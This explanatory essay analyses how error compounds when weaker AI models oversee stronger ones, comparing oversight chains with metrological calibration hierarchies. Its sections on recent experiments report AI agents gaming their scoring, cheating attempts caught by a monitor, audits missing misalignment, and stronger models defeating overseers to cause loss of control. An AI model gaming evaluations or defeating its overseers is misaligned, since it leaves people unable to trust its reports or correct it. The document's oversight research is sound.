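# How oversight error compounds when weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in a chain

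## What an oversight chain is and how it can go wrong

In an oversight chain, each overseer supervises a more capable AI model, which then supervises the next. People start by training or checking a modest model, that model does the same for a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to a model that people could not have supervised on their own. Researchers have worked on versions of this idea since 2018 as a way to keep very capable systems doing what people intend.

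Every overseer makes mistakes, and in a chain a mistake can reach every later model. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a comparable problem. Laboratories check a working instrument against a better one, and that one against a still better one, back to a primary standard, and they track the uncertainty each comparison adds. An oversight chain is more difficult because, on the hardest tasks, the people who serve as its standard are less capable than the models at the end of the chain.

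### Why people may not be enough

Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, or even whether it is safe to run.

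*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither do it nor take in enough information to judge how well a machine is doing it. Its examples include managing the security of a large computer network and setting economic policy. Developers could wait for the results, such as several years of economic growth, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. They may be tempted to train on a quick substitute instead, such as user-reported satisfaction, and a model that optimises it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

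The volume of AI output is a separate difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. Even when people are able to judge each item, there may not be enough of them to review everything.

Using models as overseers directly addresses the volume of oversight work. Arranging them in a chain is meant to divide up the difficulty of overseeing a much stronger model. The capability gap at a link is the difference in general ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. Each overseer in a chain faces only part of the gap that people would face if they supervised the strongest model directly.

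An oversight chain can work only if a weaker overseer can judge work that it could not have produced. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes an exception when the output is a bare yes or no, which can be as hard to check as to work out. It proposes asking for an explanation along with the answer, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

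### One link, then four

Suppose a company needs to know whether changes to its software are safe to install. Its engineers can judge small changes well but not large ones. The company has four models, A, B, C and D, each more capable than the one before. The engineers supervise A, A supervises B, B supervises C, and C supervises D. This chain has four links, each consisting of one overseer supervising one stronger model.

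The engineers are the anchor, the trusted source at the start of the chain. A set of verified answers could also be the anchor. Ground truth is the correct judgement, in this case whether a change really contains a fault, and error is always measured against it. The engineers' judgement can differ from ground truth because they miss faults too, and a chain that reproduced their judgement perfectly would miss the same faults.

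Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built a single link of such a chain. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, which were all it received from the small model. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers and took its accuracy as the ceiling, the best it could do on the task. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the small model's accuracy and this ceiling that the large model closes when trained on the small model's labels. It is 0 if the large model does no better than the small one and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

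The ceiling can be measured only in an experiment because, as Burns and colleagues point out, nobody will have ground truth for tasks that people cannot evaluate. In the company's chain, the engineers can measure A's errors on small changes by checking those changes themselves. By the time C supervises D, the changes may be so large that no one can tell how often C is wrong.

### Labels, approvals and scores

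Chains differ in what the overseer hands on, and "error" means something different in each case.

In a label chain, the overseer's labels become the next model's training data. The engineers mark a few thousand small changes as safe or unsafe, and model A trains on those labels. A then labels a fresh set of changes to train B, and so on to D. The error is the wrong-label rate, the share of labels that disagree with ground truth. If A labels 10,000 changes and gets 600 wrong, its rate is 6 percent. B's rate can be higher or lower, because B does not necessarily reproduce A's labels exactly. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models consistently did better than the weak models that had labelled their data, but fell well short of strong models trained on ground truth.

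In an approval chain, A tests B, perhaps by inspecting B's programs for hidden malicious functions, and decides whether B is fit to be the next overseer. If so, B examines C. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement under the name nested scalable oversight, in which trusted models oversee stronger untrusted ones that then become the trusted models of the next step. The paper treats each step as a contest that the overseer either wins or loses. The error is the link failure probability, which is the chance that oversight fails at one link. The chain succeeds only if every link does.

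An overseer can also reject a sound model, which wastes time and money but does not put a bad overseer in charge. Wrongly approving a model is worse than assigning a wrong label. One wrong label among thousands may do little harm, but a model that passes its examination dishonestly goes on to examine all the others.

Tests before release act as a form of approval, and they have wrongly let serious problems through. In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not detected misalignment this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave its own staff limited access to a model built for long-running tasks. While using it, staff encountered failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

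In a judging chain, the overseer produces scores, which are trusted because they agree with an earlier judge's. The engineers compare A's scores for a batch of software changes with their own. B's scores are then checked against A's, C's against B's and D's against C's. The error here is bias, the average amount by which a judge scores too high or too low. Suppose A gives three points too many to any change that comes with a long, confident description. If the company adjusts B until it agrees with A, B will give those changes the same three extra points, and the comparison between the two will look excellent.

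Anthropic's June document describes a small test in which a Claude model judged the next step that other Claude models proposed in a research session against the step the human researcher had taken. In 129 cases chosen because the human had taken a detour, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. A judge biased toward Claude would produce a similar figure, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 cases where the human's move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This rules out a judge that always sides with the models, but the judge could still have a milder bias toward them.

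### Random and systematic error

Two overseers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose A's 600 wrong labels are random errors, scattered over all kinds of software change. Among any hundred similar changes, B will see about 94 correct labels and six wrong ones, so it can still learn the pattern from the correct ones. Collecting more labels helps, and so does asking A several times and taking the majority answer, provided that its errors are independent.

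Now suppose that all 600 errors involve one kind of fault, which appears only when two programs run at the same time, and that A marks every change with this fault as safe. The error rate is still 6 percent, but the error is now systematic, which means it repeats in the same direction and does not average out. Ten times as many labels from A would contain ten times as many copies of the same mistake, and B could learn from them to consistently treat such changes as safe. In an approval chain, A would keep missing this fault and pass B, however often it repeated its tests.

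Weak models tend to make systematic errors, which come from what they are unable to do. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in their experiments as "instance-dependent", meaning that they depend on the particular example, and as much harder to deal with than label noise spread evenly over the data. They are also harder to correct than a known bias because no one has a list of them in advance. There is some hope, because the stronger model may already have learned to do the task correctly in its earlier training, and may need the labels only to identify the task.

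### From 2018 to 2023

The early proposals kept a person at every link. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in October 2018, a person works with several copies of the current model to answer questions that neither could answer alone, and the model then learns from the combined answers. To save human effort, though, the design includes a second model that learns to imitate the person's decisions and generates the training data in their place.

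A month later, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent trains against that reward model. The agent then helps the user evaluate the next agent, which works on harder tasks. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from purely human feedback, and each level after it relies on feedback from the level below. Leike and colleagues presented this as a research direction and said its success was not guaranteed.

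In December 2023, Burns and colleagues removed the person from the link and had the weak model do the labelling alone. A forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), describes their method as iterated amplification without the amplification step. The change made the link easy to study because it required no human raters and any pair of models would do. In the 2018 designs, a person can notice at the fourth link that something has gone wrong, but if models do all the labelling after the first link, human judgement reaches the fourth only through three intermediaries.

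By 2025 more proposals had appeared. Engels and colleagues list hierarchical supervision and Anthropic's recursive oversight among the newer ones, and note that most guarantees for such schemes had so far been qualitative. They contrast this with US aviation rules, which require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight.

### What laboratories already hand over

AI models now do much of the oversight in ordinary training. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that when developers reward a model for following a written specification or "constitution", the evaluator is usually an AI. He considers this approach very effective in the average case but brittle outside it, because it depends on how many situations the training oversight covered.

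The companies intend to go further. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028, which would work on alignment among other things. For now, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

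In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to let a small model teach a larger one. They reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached after a week. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47), but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also tried to game the scoring. One skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each problem.

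In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment closer to a real link in an oversight chain. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it ran the test because it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

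It is unclear how much this shows about weak oversight, because benchmarks, rather than Sonnet 5, determined what counted as aligned. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report on the wider study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems with public benchmarks partly because flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed on tasks that are hard to supervise. Models still did part of the checking. Some of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and in the study's main experiments Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the automated researchers and the monitor that approved their code. Opus 4.8 also reviewed about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

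Later links may be harder to supervise than these. OpenAI's main bet for monitoring its models is reading their written reasoning, but Pachocki reports that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing" as the models improve. In June, Anthropic wrote that models that build their own successors might find alignment solutions people have missed. It also wrote that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", and that people might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

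### The question in exact form

Let e(n) be the error after n links. In a label chain, it is the nth model's wrong-label rate. In an approval chain, it is the probability that at least one of the first n links has failed. In a judging chain, it is the size of the nth judge's bias relative to ground truth. As links are added, e(n) could approach a limit, grow by about the same amount with every link, or grow by more with each link than with the one before. Rates and probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent, so for them a limit is reassuring only if it is low enough for the last model's judgements to be useful.

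## How calibration hierarchies budget and bound uncertainty

Calibration laboratories plan for how error will grow along a chain. They estimate the uncertainty that each step adds, combine the estimates with a standard formula, and try to keep every standard much more accurate than the instruments it calibrates. As a result, nearly all the error in a shop scale's readings can come from the scale itself, even if it is many steps away from the definition of the kilogram.

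To calibrate an instrument, a technician first finds out how it responds to a standard of known value, then uses the result to correct its later readings. The international vocabulary of metrology, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *calibration hierarchy* as a "sequence of calibrations from a reference to the final measuring system", in which each result depends on the one before it. A note to the entry adds: "Measurement uncertainty necessarily increases along the sequence of calibrations."

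Uncertainty has to increase at each step down the hierarchy because comparing an instrument with a standard cannot remove the doubt about the standard's own value, and the comparison adds more doubt. Error in an oversight chain does not have to increase in this way. A balance gets all its information about the kilogram from calibration, whereas a strong model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on its overseer's labels and can end up more accurate than its overseer, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

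The vocabulary also defines metrological traceability as a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument or a laboratory. Under the definition, reproduced in *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the uncertainty. The definition requires documentation so that auditors can check each stage.

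### From the kilogram to a shop scale

Until May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype. It is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, and laboratories need difficult experiments to get from that value to the mass of an actual object. Some use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with a known electromagnetic force. Others add up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

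The experiments disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from the international committee responsible for mass measurement (CCM), explains that the institutes therefore agreed to take the kilogram from an average of their results. The third such consensus value took effect on 1 March 2026, according to *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the system. The value's standard uncertainty, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, is 20 micrograms (µg), or 20 billionths of a kilogram.

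*Fundamentals of Mass Determination* (Borys, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) describes the rest of the route in Germany. The German national institute keeps a platinum-iridium cylinder, prototype number 52, which it links to the BIPM's working standards. In 2010 the BIPM measured the cylinder's mass as 1.000000292 kg, with a standard uncertainty of 6 µg. This is smaller than today's 20 µg because the international prototype was then still exactly one kilogram by definition.

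The institute then transfers the value to stainless steel secondary standards, which Borys and colleagues call the most difficult step. Air buoys up every object in proportion to its volume, and a kilogram of steel takes up about 78 cubic centimetres more than a kilogram of platinum-iridium. In ordinary air, the steel therefore appears about 94 milligrams (mg) lighter, and the institute has to correct for this. An error of one part in a thousand in the air density would shift the result by 94 µg, several times the uncertainty of the kilogram itself.

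The unit passes from the secondary standards to the reference standards of calibration laboratories and inspection authorities, then to working standards, and finally to scales. Inspectors check scales used in trade every one to four years.

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sorts the weights used along this route into accuracy classes, and laboratories usually calibrate each class with weights from the next more accurate class. For each class, OIML (2004) sets a maximum error and requires that twice the standard uncertainty be no more than a third of that error. The table shows these limits for 1 kg weights.

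| Level | Maximum error | Largest standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus value of the kilogram | none set | 0.020 mg |
| Class E1 weight | 0.5 mg | 0.083 mg |
| Class E2 weight | 1.6 mg | 0.27 mg |
| Class F1 weight | 5 mg | 0.83 mg |
| Class F2 weight | 16 mg | 2.7 mg |
| Class M1 weight | 50 mg | 8.3 mg |
| Shop scale that shows whole grams | not considered here | 290 mg from rounding alone |

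The last row is a calculation. When such a scale shows 1,000 g, the load could be from 999.5 g to 1,000.5 g. If all these values are equally likely, the method in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) gives a standard uncertainty of half the range divided by the square root of three, or about 290 mg. That is about 14,000 times the uncertainty at the top of the table and 35 times that of the M1 weight.

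### How one error reaches every later reading

*Modelling Metrological Traceability* uses a balance to show how a standard's error carries over into later measurements. Each reading on the balance contains a fixed offset and a small random error. To find the offset, a technician weighs a standard and subtracts its certified mass from the reading. The technician then subtracts this offset from every later reading.

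Suppose the certificate gives 1,000.000 g but the weight's true mass is 999.999 g, so the certificate is 1 mg too high. Suppose also that the balance reads 3 mg too high, and ignore random error for now. The balance shows 1,000.002 g, and the technician concludes that the offset is 2 mg. For an object of exactly 500 g, the balance then shows 500.003 g, which the technician corrects to 500.001 g. The certificate's 1 mg error has passed into this result and will pass into every other result from this balance until the next calibration.

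With the random errors included, the true mass M of an object is

M = x − (c − m) − E + (r₁ − r₂)

Here x is the reading for the object, c is the reading for the standard during calibration, and m is the mass on the certificate. E is the certificate's error, r₁ is the random error in the calibration reading, and r₂ is the random error in the later reading. The technician knows x, c and m, so reports x − (c − m). The other terms are the error in that report. E includes errors from earlier calibrations, because another laboratory measured the standard with a balance that it had calibrated against a better standard, and so on up to the primary standard.

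Averaging a hundred weighings of the object nearly eliminates r₂ but does not change E or r₁. The error r₁ was random when it occurred, but the technician built it into the correction, so it now shifts every result by the same amount. A calibration can thus turn random error into systematic error. Something similar could happen in a label chain if the next model learned an accidental pattern in a small batch of labels as though it were a rule.

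If the technician weighs two objects on this balance and subtracts one result from the other, E and r₁ cancel. The difference can be almost exactly right even though both masses are wrong. In the earlier example, the three-point bias that judge B inherited from judge A stayed hidden in the same way.

### Combining the uncertainties

Nobody knows the actual values of E, r₁ and r₂. If a laboratory knew them, it would correct for them. It can estimate how large each is likely to be, and then combine the estimates with what JCGM calls the law of propagation of uncertainty. For independent inputs, the combined standard uncertainty u of a result satisfies

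u² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + … + (cₙuₙ)²

Each input has a standard uncertainty (u₁, u₂ and so on) and a sensitivity coefficient (c₁, c₂ and so on). The coefficient is how much the result changes per unit change in that input. A laboratory can calculate it as the partial derivative of the result with respect to the input, or measure it by changing that input while holding the others constant.

In the balance equation, every error term has a coefficient of plus or minus 1, and squaring removes the signs. JCGM gives a similar example in which a voltage has two sources of uncertainty, 12 and 8.7 microvolts. Their combined uncertainty is 15 microvolts, less than their sum of 20.7, because independent errors often partly cancel.

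The buoyancy correction has a coefficient far from 1. The correction equals the density of the air multiplied by the difference in volume between the two weights, so its sensitivity to air density is that difference in volume. If a laboratory knows the air density to within 0.0002 mg per cubic centimetre, this uncertainty contributes about 16 µg when it compares platinum-iridium with steel, but only 0.1 µg when it compares two steel weights whose volumes differ by half a cubic centimetre. The same uncertainty can therefore matter much more at one step of a chain than at another.

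The law is an approximation that works when the result changes roughly linearly with small changes in its inputs. It also requires independent inputs, and JCGM provides a longer formula for inputs with correlated errors.

Laboratories usually report an expanded uncertainty, U, which is the combined standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor, k. They usually set k = 2, so if errors are normally distributed, the true value lies within U of the reported value about 95 percent of the time.

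### A small uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists every source of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and how they combine. Suppose a laboratory calibrates a 1 kg class F1 weight against a class E2 reference weight. The budget uses sources that OIML lists for this kind of calibration, but the figures are invented for illustration. All the sensitivity coefficients are 1.

| Source | Standard uncertainty (mg) | Squared |
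|---|---|---|
| Reference weight, from its certificate | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Change in the reference weight since its calibration | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Scatter between repeated weighings | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Air buoyancy | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Balance | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Combined | 0.34 | 0.1150 |

The expanded uncertainty is twice 0.34 mg, or 0.68 mg. OIML allows up to 1.67 mg, a third of the 5 mg maximum error for this class, so the calibration qualifies.

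The laboratory calculates the scatter from its own repeated weighings. In a JCGM example that uses temperature, twenty readings have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, and dividing by the square root of twenty gives their average a standard uncertainty of 0.33 °C. For the reference weight, the laboratory relies on a certificate that gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.50 mg with k = 2, and halves it to get a standard uncertainty of 0.25 mg. This one entry in the budget includes the uncertainty from all the calibrations above the laboratory in the chain.

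The budget also shows which improvements would help most. A reference weight with half the uncertainty would reduce the combined uncertainty by about 23 percent, while a perfect balance would reduce it by only about 4 percent. Because the entries are squared before they are added, the largest ones contribute most of the total, and a laboratory can usually neglect the very small ones.

A laboratory can safely neglect a source of uncertainty only if it has considered that source. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that leaving out a meaningful source can break a traceability chain. A developer who drew up an uncertainty budget for an oversight chain would face this problem at every link. The developer could easily enter the wrong-label rate on questions that people can check, but the entry for mistakes on questions that nobody can check would be a guess,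 and it could be the largest in the budget.

### Why laboratories aim for four to one

Calibration laboratories customarily aim for a standard about four times as accurate as the instrument it calibrates. The law of propagation explains why such a ratio is enough. Let u be the uncertainty that the last level of a hierarchy contributes by itself. With a ratio of 4:1, the level above contributes u/4, the next one up u/16, and so on. If the errors are independent, the total satisfies

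total² = u² × (1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …) = u² × 16/15

The square root of 16/15 is about 1.033, so all the upstream levels together, however many there are, add only about 3 percent to the last level's own uncertainty. Even if all the errors were in the same direction and the uncertainties added directly, the total would stay below 4/3 of u.

For a ratio of r, the total cannot exceed u divided by the square root of (1 − 1/r²). The maximum errors for OIML's main weight classes increase by a factor of about 3.2 from one class to the next, and at that ratio the upstream levels add about 5 percent. OIML's *Principles for the establishment of hierarchy schemes for measuring instruments* (1982) calls it unrealistic to fix one ratio for all quantities, because ratios in practice vary between 2 and 10. The upstream levels add at most 15 percent at a ratio of 2 and 0.5 percent at a ratio of 10.

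If every level contributes the same uncertainty u, the total is no longer bounded, even though each new level adds less than the one before. The total grows as the square root of the number of levels, reaching 2u after four levels and 10u after a hundred.

Uncertainty can grow quickly over a long calibration chain, as it has for small masses. To get from 1 kg down to smaller weights, a laboratory compares the kilogram with two 500 g weights together, then compares combinations of smaller weights until it has a value for 100 g. The next round starts from that weight, and reaching 1 mg takes six rounds. Borys and colleagues describe a scheme that uses ten weighings to find seven unknown masses in each round, so the laboratory has more equations than unknowns and can find the values that fit them best. Even so, Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability*, report that uncertainty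 used to increase in proportion to the number of comparisons, faster than the square-root rule for independent errors. Since 2019, a laboratory with a suitable Kibble balance has been able to measure small masses directly and avoid most of the chain.

The 4:1 bound depends on letting accuracy fall at every level. In the mass hierarchy, the uncertainty inherited from earlier levels is small compared with what the last instrument contributes, but total uncertainty still grows enormously between the consensus value and the shop scale. That is acceptable because a grocer doesn't need to weigh food to the microgram. An oversight chain has a stricter requirement. In the software company described earlier, three steps of 4:1 would make model D 64 times less accurate than model A, and the engineers would not accept that in the model that judges the largest and riskiest changes. If they need about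 the same accuracy at every link, the case of equal uncertainties is the closer comparison.

### Leaving a margin for the examiner's error

Measurement error can make a weight appear to meet its error limit when it does not. OIML therefore tells laboratories to subtract their expanded uncertainty from the limit before they accept a weight. Metrologists call this margin a guard band.

For the F1 weight in the budget, the limit is 5 mg and the expanded uncertainty is 0.68 mg. The laboratory accepts the weight only if its measured mass is within 4.32 mg of 1 kg. It rejects a weight that measures 4.5 mg too heavy, because the true excess could be as much as 5.18 mg. (Strictly, the limits apply to "conventional mass", a value that assumes standard air and a standard density.)

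Guard bands make bad weights less likely to pass, but they also lead laboratories to reject some good ones. A laboratory with the largest uncertainty that OIML permits, 1.67 mg, would have to reject any weight whose error exceeds 3.33 mg. A laboratory with a smaller uncertainty would reject fewer good weights.

Guard bands would suit an approval chain, where wrongly approving a model is worse than wrongly rejecting one. If model A's test scores for B could be off by five points, A could require five points more than B needs. This works only if somebody knows how far off A's scores can be. A margin based on A's errors in judging small software changes may be much too narrow for large changes.

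### Keeping standards from drifting

Standards wear, collect dirt and are occasionally damaged over time and with use, so a calibration is good only for a limited period. Any handling can also alter a standard. Borys and colleagues advise keeping the interval between calibrations as long as possible, but short enough to catch any significant change.

The BIPM handles this conflict by using some of its standards much less than others. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) describes how it divides its 12 platinum-iridium working standards into three groups. Six are used routinely to calibrate national standards. Once a year, the BIPM checks them against another three, which it uses only for that yearly round. Every five years it checks those three against the last three, which otherwise stay in storage. If handling has changed the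 everyday standards, comparing them with the rarely used ones will show it. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty from any drift in the BIPM's mass unit between 2019 and 2025 at 5 µg.

Laboratories further down also watch for changes between calibrations. Ehrlich and Rasberry (1998), in *Metrological Timelines in Traceability*, recommend regularly measuring the same object with the main standard and with separate control standards, and charting the results. If only the main standard's result changes, the laboratory should correct for the shift or add it to the uncertainty. All the standards should differ in design, so that they are less likely to drift together. The laboratory should also make these checks before it sends a standard away for calibration and after the standard returns, in case it was damaged in transit.

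An AI overseer's error rate can change even when the model stays the same, because the models it oversees produce new kinds of work. A company could regularly test each overseer on a fixed set of software changes with known faults. This would show whether the overseer had changed. To detect changes in the work as well, engineers would have to keep adding recent examples that they could verify.

### Comparing results between laboratories

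A control chart cannot reveal an error that has been there from the start. Laboratories look for such errors by measuring the same thing independently and comparing results. In the third international comparison of the kilogram, which ended in 2025, ten institutes measured the masses of standards with their own experiments and brought the standards to the BIPM. Seven used Kibble or joule balances and three used silicon spheres. Since these two approaches rely on different physics, an error peculiar to one should show up as a disagreement with the other.

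Stock and Davidson compare the results with values from the BIPM's own standards. The Swiss institute's result was 51 µg lower, with a standard uncertainty of 54 µg, and the Canadian institute's was 9.5 µg higher, with an uncertainty of 12 µg. The average for the three comparisons since 2019 was 14.9 µg below the BIPM's values, with a calculated uncertainty of only 4.7 µg.

The CCM did not use either figure as it stood. It limits each change in the consensus value to 5 µg, so that the world's mass scale does not jump whenever an experiment improves or another institute joins. This put the new value at 12 µg below the BIPM's scale instead of 14.9 µg. The committee also kept the uncertainty at 20 µg, in effect trusting the observed disagreement among experiments more than the calculation. That uncertainty is typical of a single mature experiment and large enough to cover the disagreement among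 the best ones.

Laboratories can also test a whole chain. Ehrlich and Rasberry describe a testing laboratory that normally has its standard calibrated by an intermediate laboratory, which depends on a higher one. If the testing laboratory sends its standard straight to the higher laboratory, it can compare the two routes and see whether its uncertainty estimate was realistic. They add that cost and time often prevent this. The equivalent in an oversight chain is re-anchoring, or comparing a later link directly with the anchor instead of only with the link before it. The engineers could check some of model C's labels themselves, without going through A and B, if they could judge the changes.

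### Traceable results that are not good enough

A measurement can be traceable and still be useless for a particular job. Possolo and colleagues, in guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that traceability does not limit the size of the uncertainty. They cite the international vocabulary's warning that traceability "does not ensure that the measurement uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose". Traceability does not rule out mistakes either. A scale that shows only whole grams may have flawless calibration records back to the Planck constant, but a pharmacist cannot use it to measure 200 mg of a drug.

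The same distinction applies to an oversight chain. A developer could document every link from the engineers to model D, with an honest error estimate for each, and find that D misses one dangerous change in five. Even with complete records, D's approval would not be a good reason for the company to install software.

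## The arithmetic of error along an oversight chain

An oversight chain may start with its least accurate judges, the people, whereas a calibration hierarchy starts with its most accurate standard. The law of propagation of uncertainty gives the same total in either order, but a total that is acceptable for a calibration hierarchy may be useless for an oversight chain.

Take four levels that contribute independent standard uncertainties of 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16, in any unit, with sensitivity coefficients of 1. The total is

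√(4² + 1² + (1/4)² + (1/16)²) = 4.13

Suppose the four levels of a chain have independent errors of 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The total error, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 4.13. In a calibration hierarchy, the last instrument has the error of 4, so the levels above it add only 3 percent to its own error. In an oversight chain, the order is reversed. The engineers at the start have the error of 4 and the last model has the error of 1/16, so the total is about 66 times the last model's own error.

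The best place to spend effort also shifts to the engineers. Halving their uncertainty would lower the total by almost half, while making the last model perfect would lower it by about a hundredth of a percent. Because squares are never negative, no number of better models can bring the total below 4. The chain can therefore be more accurate than the engineers who anchor it only if some link removes part of the error it receives.

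Approvals, copied labels and labels that the next model partly corrects each need a different formula.

### Approval chains

Because every link in an approval chain has to succeed, the chain's chance of success is the product of the links' chances, provided that the links are independent. Five links that each succeed 95 percent of the time give 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the chain fails 23 percent of the time. A chain of fourteen such links is more likely to fail than to succeed. If every link has the same failure probability p, the error after n links is

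e(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This grows by almost p per link at first, then more slowly as it approaches 1.

The product rule comes from missile engineering. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) attributes it to the mathematician Robert Lusser, a consultant on the German V-1 missile during the Second World War. The first ten V-1s had reportedly all failed despite careful work and high-quality parts. Lusser showed that a system that needs all its components to work can be unreliable even when each one is good, because there are so many of them.

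The link failure probability differs from the rate at which an overseer misses bad models, because it also depends on how many candidates are bad. Suppose a fifth of the candidates for model B are unsound and A misses a quarter of those. Then 5 percent of all candidates are unsound and pass. If the company replaces each rejected candidate until one passes, and A never rejects a sound one, the chance that the approved model is unsound is 5 in 85, or 5.9 percent. Engels and colleagues make the harsher assumption that the stronger model always tries to defeat its overseer, so every miss in their games is a failure.

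Real links may not be independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. Even then, the chance that at least one of five links fails is between the failure probability of the worst link, here 5 percent, and the sum of all five probabilities, here 25 percent. If the links are independent, the chance is near the top of that range. If they tend to fail together, the chain fails less often than the product rule predicts, as PTC's *Product Rule* explains for components in series.

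A constant p is probably the less realistic assumption. Later overseers judge harder work, and the gap in capability may differ from link to link, so Engels and colleagues calculate each probability from the two models' ratings. The rule also leaves out recovery. If the company catches an unsound B before B has approved anything, it can go back a step, which makes the chain more likely to succeed than the formula implies.

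Engels and colleagues also consider a developer who runs the whole chain repeatedly, where any one failure means permanent loss of control. If each run fails with probability P, the chance of still being in control halves after log(½)/log(1 − P) runs, which is 2.7 runs for the five-link chain. A company that used this chain for a new generation of models every six months would have an even chance of permanently losing control within about 16 months.

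### Label chains with independent flips

Suppose the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and each model passes on the label it received except for an occasional random flip. After two links, a label is wrong only if exactly one of them flipped it, because a second flip restores the original. With flip rates f₁ and f₂, the error rate is

f₁(1 − f₂) + f₂(1 − f₁) = f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂

Doubling this and subtracting it from 1 gives (1 − 2f₁)(1 − 2f₂). The same step works for every further link, so for n links

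1 − 2e(n) = (1 − 2f₁)(1 − 2f₂) … (1 − 2fₙ)

If five links each flip 5 percent of labels, the right-hand side is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the error rate is about 20.5 percent. About 22.6 percent of labels are flipped at least once, but some of those are flipped back.

Information theorists call such a link a binary symmetric channel. In a problem set from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, students have to prove that a chain of identical channels behaves like a single, noisier one. As the chain gets longer, its error rate approaches 50 percent, at which point the labels contain no information about the ground truth.

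If the engineers' own labels contain random errors, their error rate adds one more factor to the formula. Engineers who are wrong 5 percent of the time would raise the chain's error to 23.4 percent. No factor can be greater than 1 if each flip rate is at most a half, so this chain cannot be more accurate than its anchor either.

The formula assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. That is doubtful for software faults, which are rare and easy to overlook. Suppose 2 percent of changes contain a fault, and each link relabels as "safe" 5 percent of the changes still labeled "unsafe", but never does the reverse. After five links, only 0.45 percent of all labels are wrong, but the chain has missed 22.6 percent of the faults, and with more links it would eventually miss them all. The company would notice this only if it tracked missed faults and false alarms separately.

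The assumption that flips are independent fits even less well. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the input determines a weak model's mistakes, so the same example gets the same wrong label each time. The next model also learns from all the labels together instead of copying them one by one. The formula is therefore too pessimistic about random errors and leaves out systematic ones.

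### Chains that partly correct

A student model's error rate is at most its teacher's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Lang and colleagues call this the trivial bound, and it needs no assumption about independence. If the teacher is wrong on 20 percent of examples and the student disagrees with it on 2 percent, the student is wrong on at most 22 percent. But the bound counts every disagreement as a new mistake, when some may be corrections.

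A slightly more general formula allows for correction:

e(n + 1) = a × e(n) + b

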